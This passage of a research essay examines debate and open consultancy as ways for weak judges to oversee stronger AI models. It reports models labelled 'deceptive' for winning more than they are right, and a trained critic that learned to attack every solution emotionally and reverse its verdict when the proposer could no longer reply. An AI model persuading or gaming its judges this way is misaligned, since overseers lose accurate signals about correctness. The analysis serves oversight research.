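If the judge were perfect, an open consultant's win rate would equal q. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) therefore plotted win rate against accuracy for four small vision-language models. The models answered questions about images that the judge, a text-only model, could not see. The paper used only questions on which two of the models disagreed, and each model defended the answer it believed.

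Adhikari and Lapata call a model deceptive if it wins more often than it is right, and evasive if it wins less often. Across the pooled datasets, every model except Qwen2.5-VL was deceptive in consultancy. In debate, win rates rose with accuracy and were close to it. Averaged over the datasets, the judge was right on 47% to 60% of questions in consultancy, depending on the model, and on 59% to 61% in debate.

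"Deceptive" is a strong word here, because each model believed its answer and the gap may say as much about a credulous judge. The plot also has a blind spot. From the formulas,

W − q = (1 − q)i − q(1 − c)

A consultant's win rate minus its accuracy equals the share of questions where the judge accepts a wrong answer minus the share where it rejects a right one. If these two shares are equal, the consultant lies on the line where win rate equals accuracy, however many errors the judge makes. For example, a consultant that is right half the time and wins half the time whatever it says would look ideal on a plot of win rate against accuracy, even though its judge is guessing.

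The rules of debate also push win rates and accuracy closer together. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right and exactly one wins, so their average accuracy and average win rate are both 50%. This means they can't both be deceptive overall, whereas two consultants can, because they face the judge separately. Nearly half of the debates used yes-or-no questions. The stronger evidence for debate is that more accurate models tended to win more often. The rules do not guarantee this, and it did not happen in consultancy.

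Adhikari and Lapata trained models on the judge's written reasoning, not on how often the models persuaded the judge. Training on reasoning from debates raised one weak model's average accuracy from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on reasoning from consultancies instead lowered it to 43.4%, even though there were about twice as many examples. This suggests that the reasoning from debates was more useful for training, but the study did not train a consultant to win.

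### People did worse than they would have by deferring

Human judges can also do worse than they would by always accepting the consultant's answer. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a language model for as long as they liked. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

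Participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its initial answers, a statistically significant difference. They showed some discernment, since they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. But with q at 75%, a judge has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it rejects right ones to do better than accepting every answer, and the participants did not.

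Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much as in double consultancy. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did. They did better on the questions where the model was wrong. This result is exploratory, but it resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw with model judges in open debate.

Even when judges got those questions right, it was not always through their own scrutiny. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. Researchers who estimate i should therefore record both the answer the consultant gave beforehand and the one it defended in the session.

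The model had no training in persuading these judges. Recchia and colleagues agree with Roger that such training would make open consultancy a harder baseline to beat, and note that it is hard to beat reliably even without that training.

### Training a consultant that picks its own answers

A 2026 experiment did train its consultant. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, a medium-sized open model, on the harder problems in a set of competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In consultancy, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In debate, a critic argued against each solution and was trained alongside the model that proposed it. Another version rewarded the model for matching the answer key, to show what perfect supervision would achieve.

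The main measure was q, the share of solutions that were correct. It rose in every version. With the weak judge, debate ended with a higher q than consultancy and a lower q than training on the answer key. When the judge was as capable as the proposer, the versions were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

In the longer form of debate, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, even though the proposer's solutions kept improving. It fell because the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language. It sometimes called a solution correct in its first speech and then condemned it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

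Suppose the share of the proposer's answers that are correct (q) rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the rate at which the judge accepts its answers falls from 90% to 40% for correct answers (c) and from 30% to 5% for incorrect ones (i). The proposer has become much better at mathematics, but its win rate has halved from 66% to 33%, and the judge's accuracy has dropped from 82% to 51%. Anyone who plotted accuracy against win rate would conclude that the training had gone badly.

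The proposer may still have improved because training compared eight attempts at each problem with one another, so only differences in reward mattered. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects incorrect ones even more often. The fall in the judge's accuracy is harmless if developers use only the trained proposer's solutions, but not if they also rely on the judge to check those solutions after training.

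The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, so debate's lead over consultancy is only suggestive. The rise in the consultant's own accuracy is relevant to Roger's argument because training rewarded the consultant for choosing whatever the weak judge would accept. But in the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), training against a weaker judge with no critic had the opposite effect. Whether a consultant learns to choose correct answers may therefore depend on how easily it can find wrong answers that its judge rates above correct ones, and perhaps on how long the training runs.
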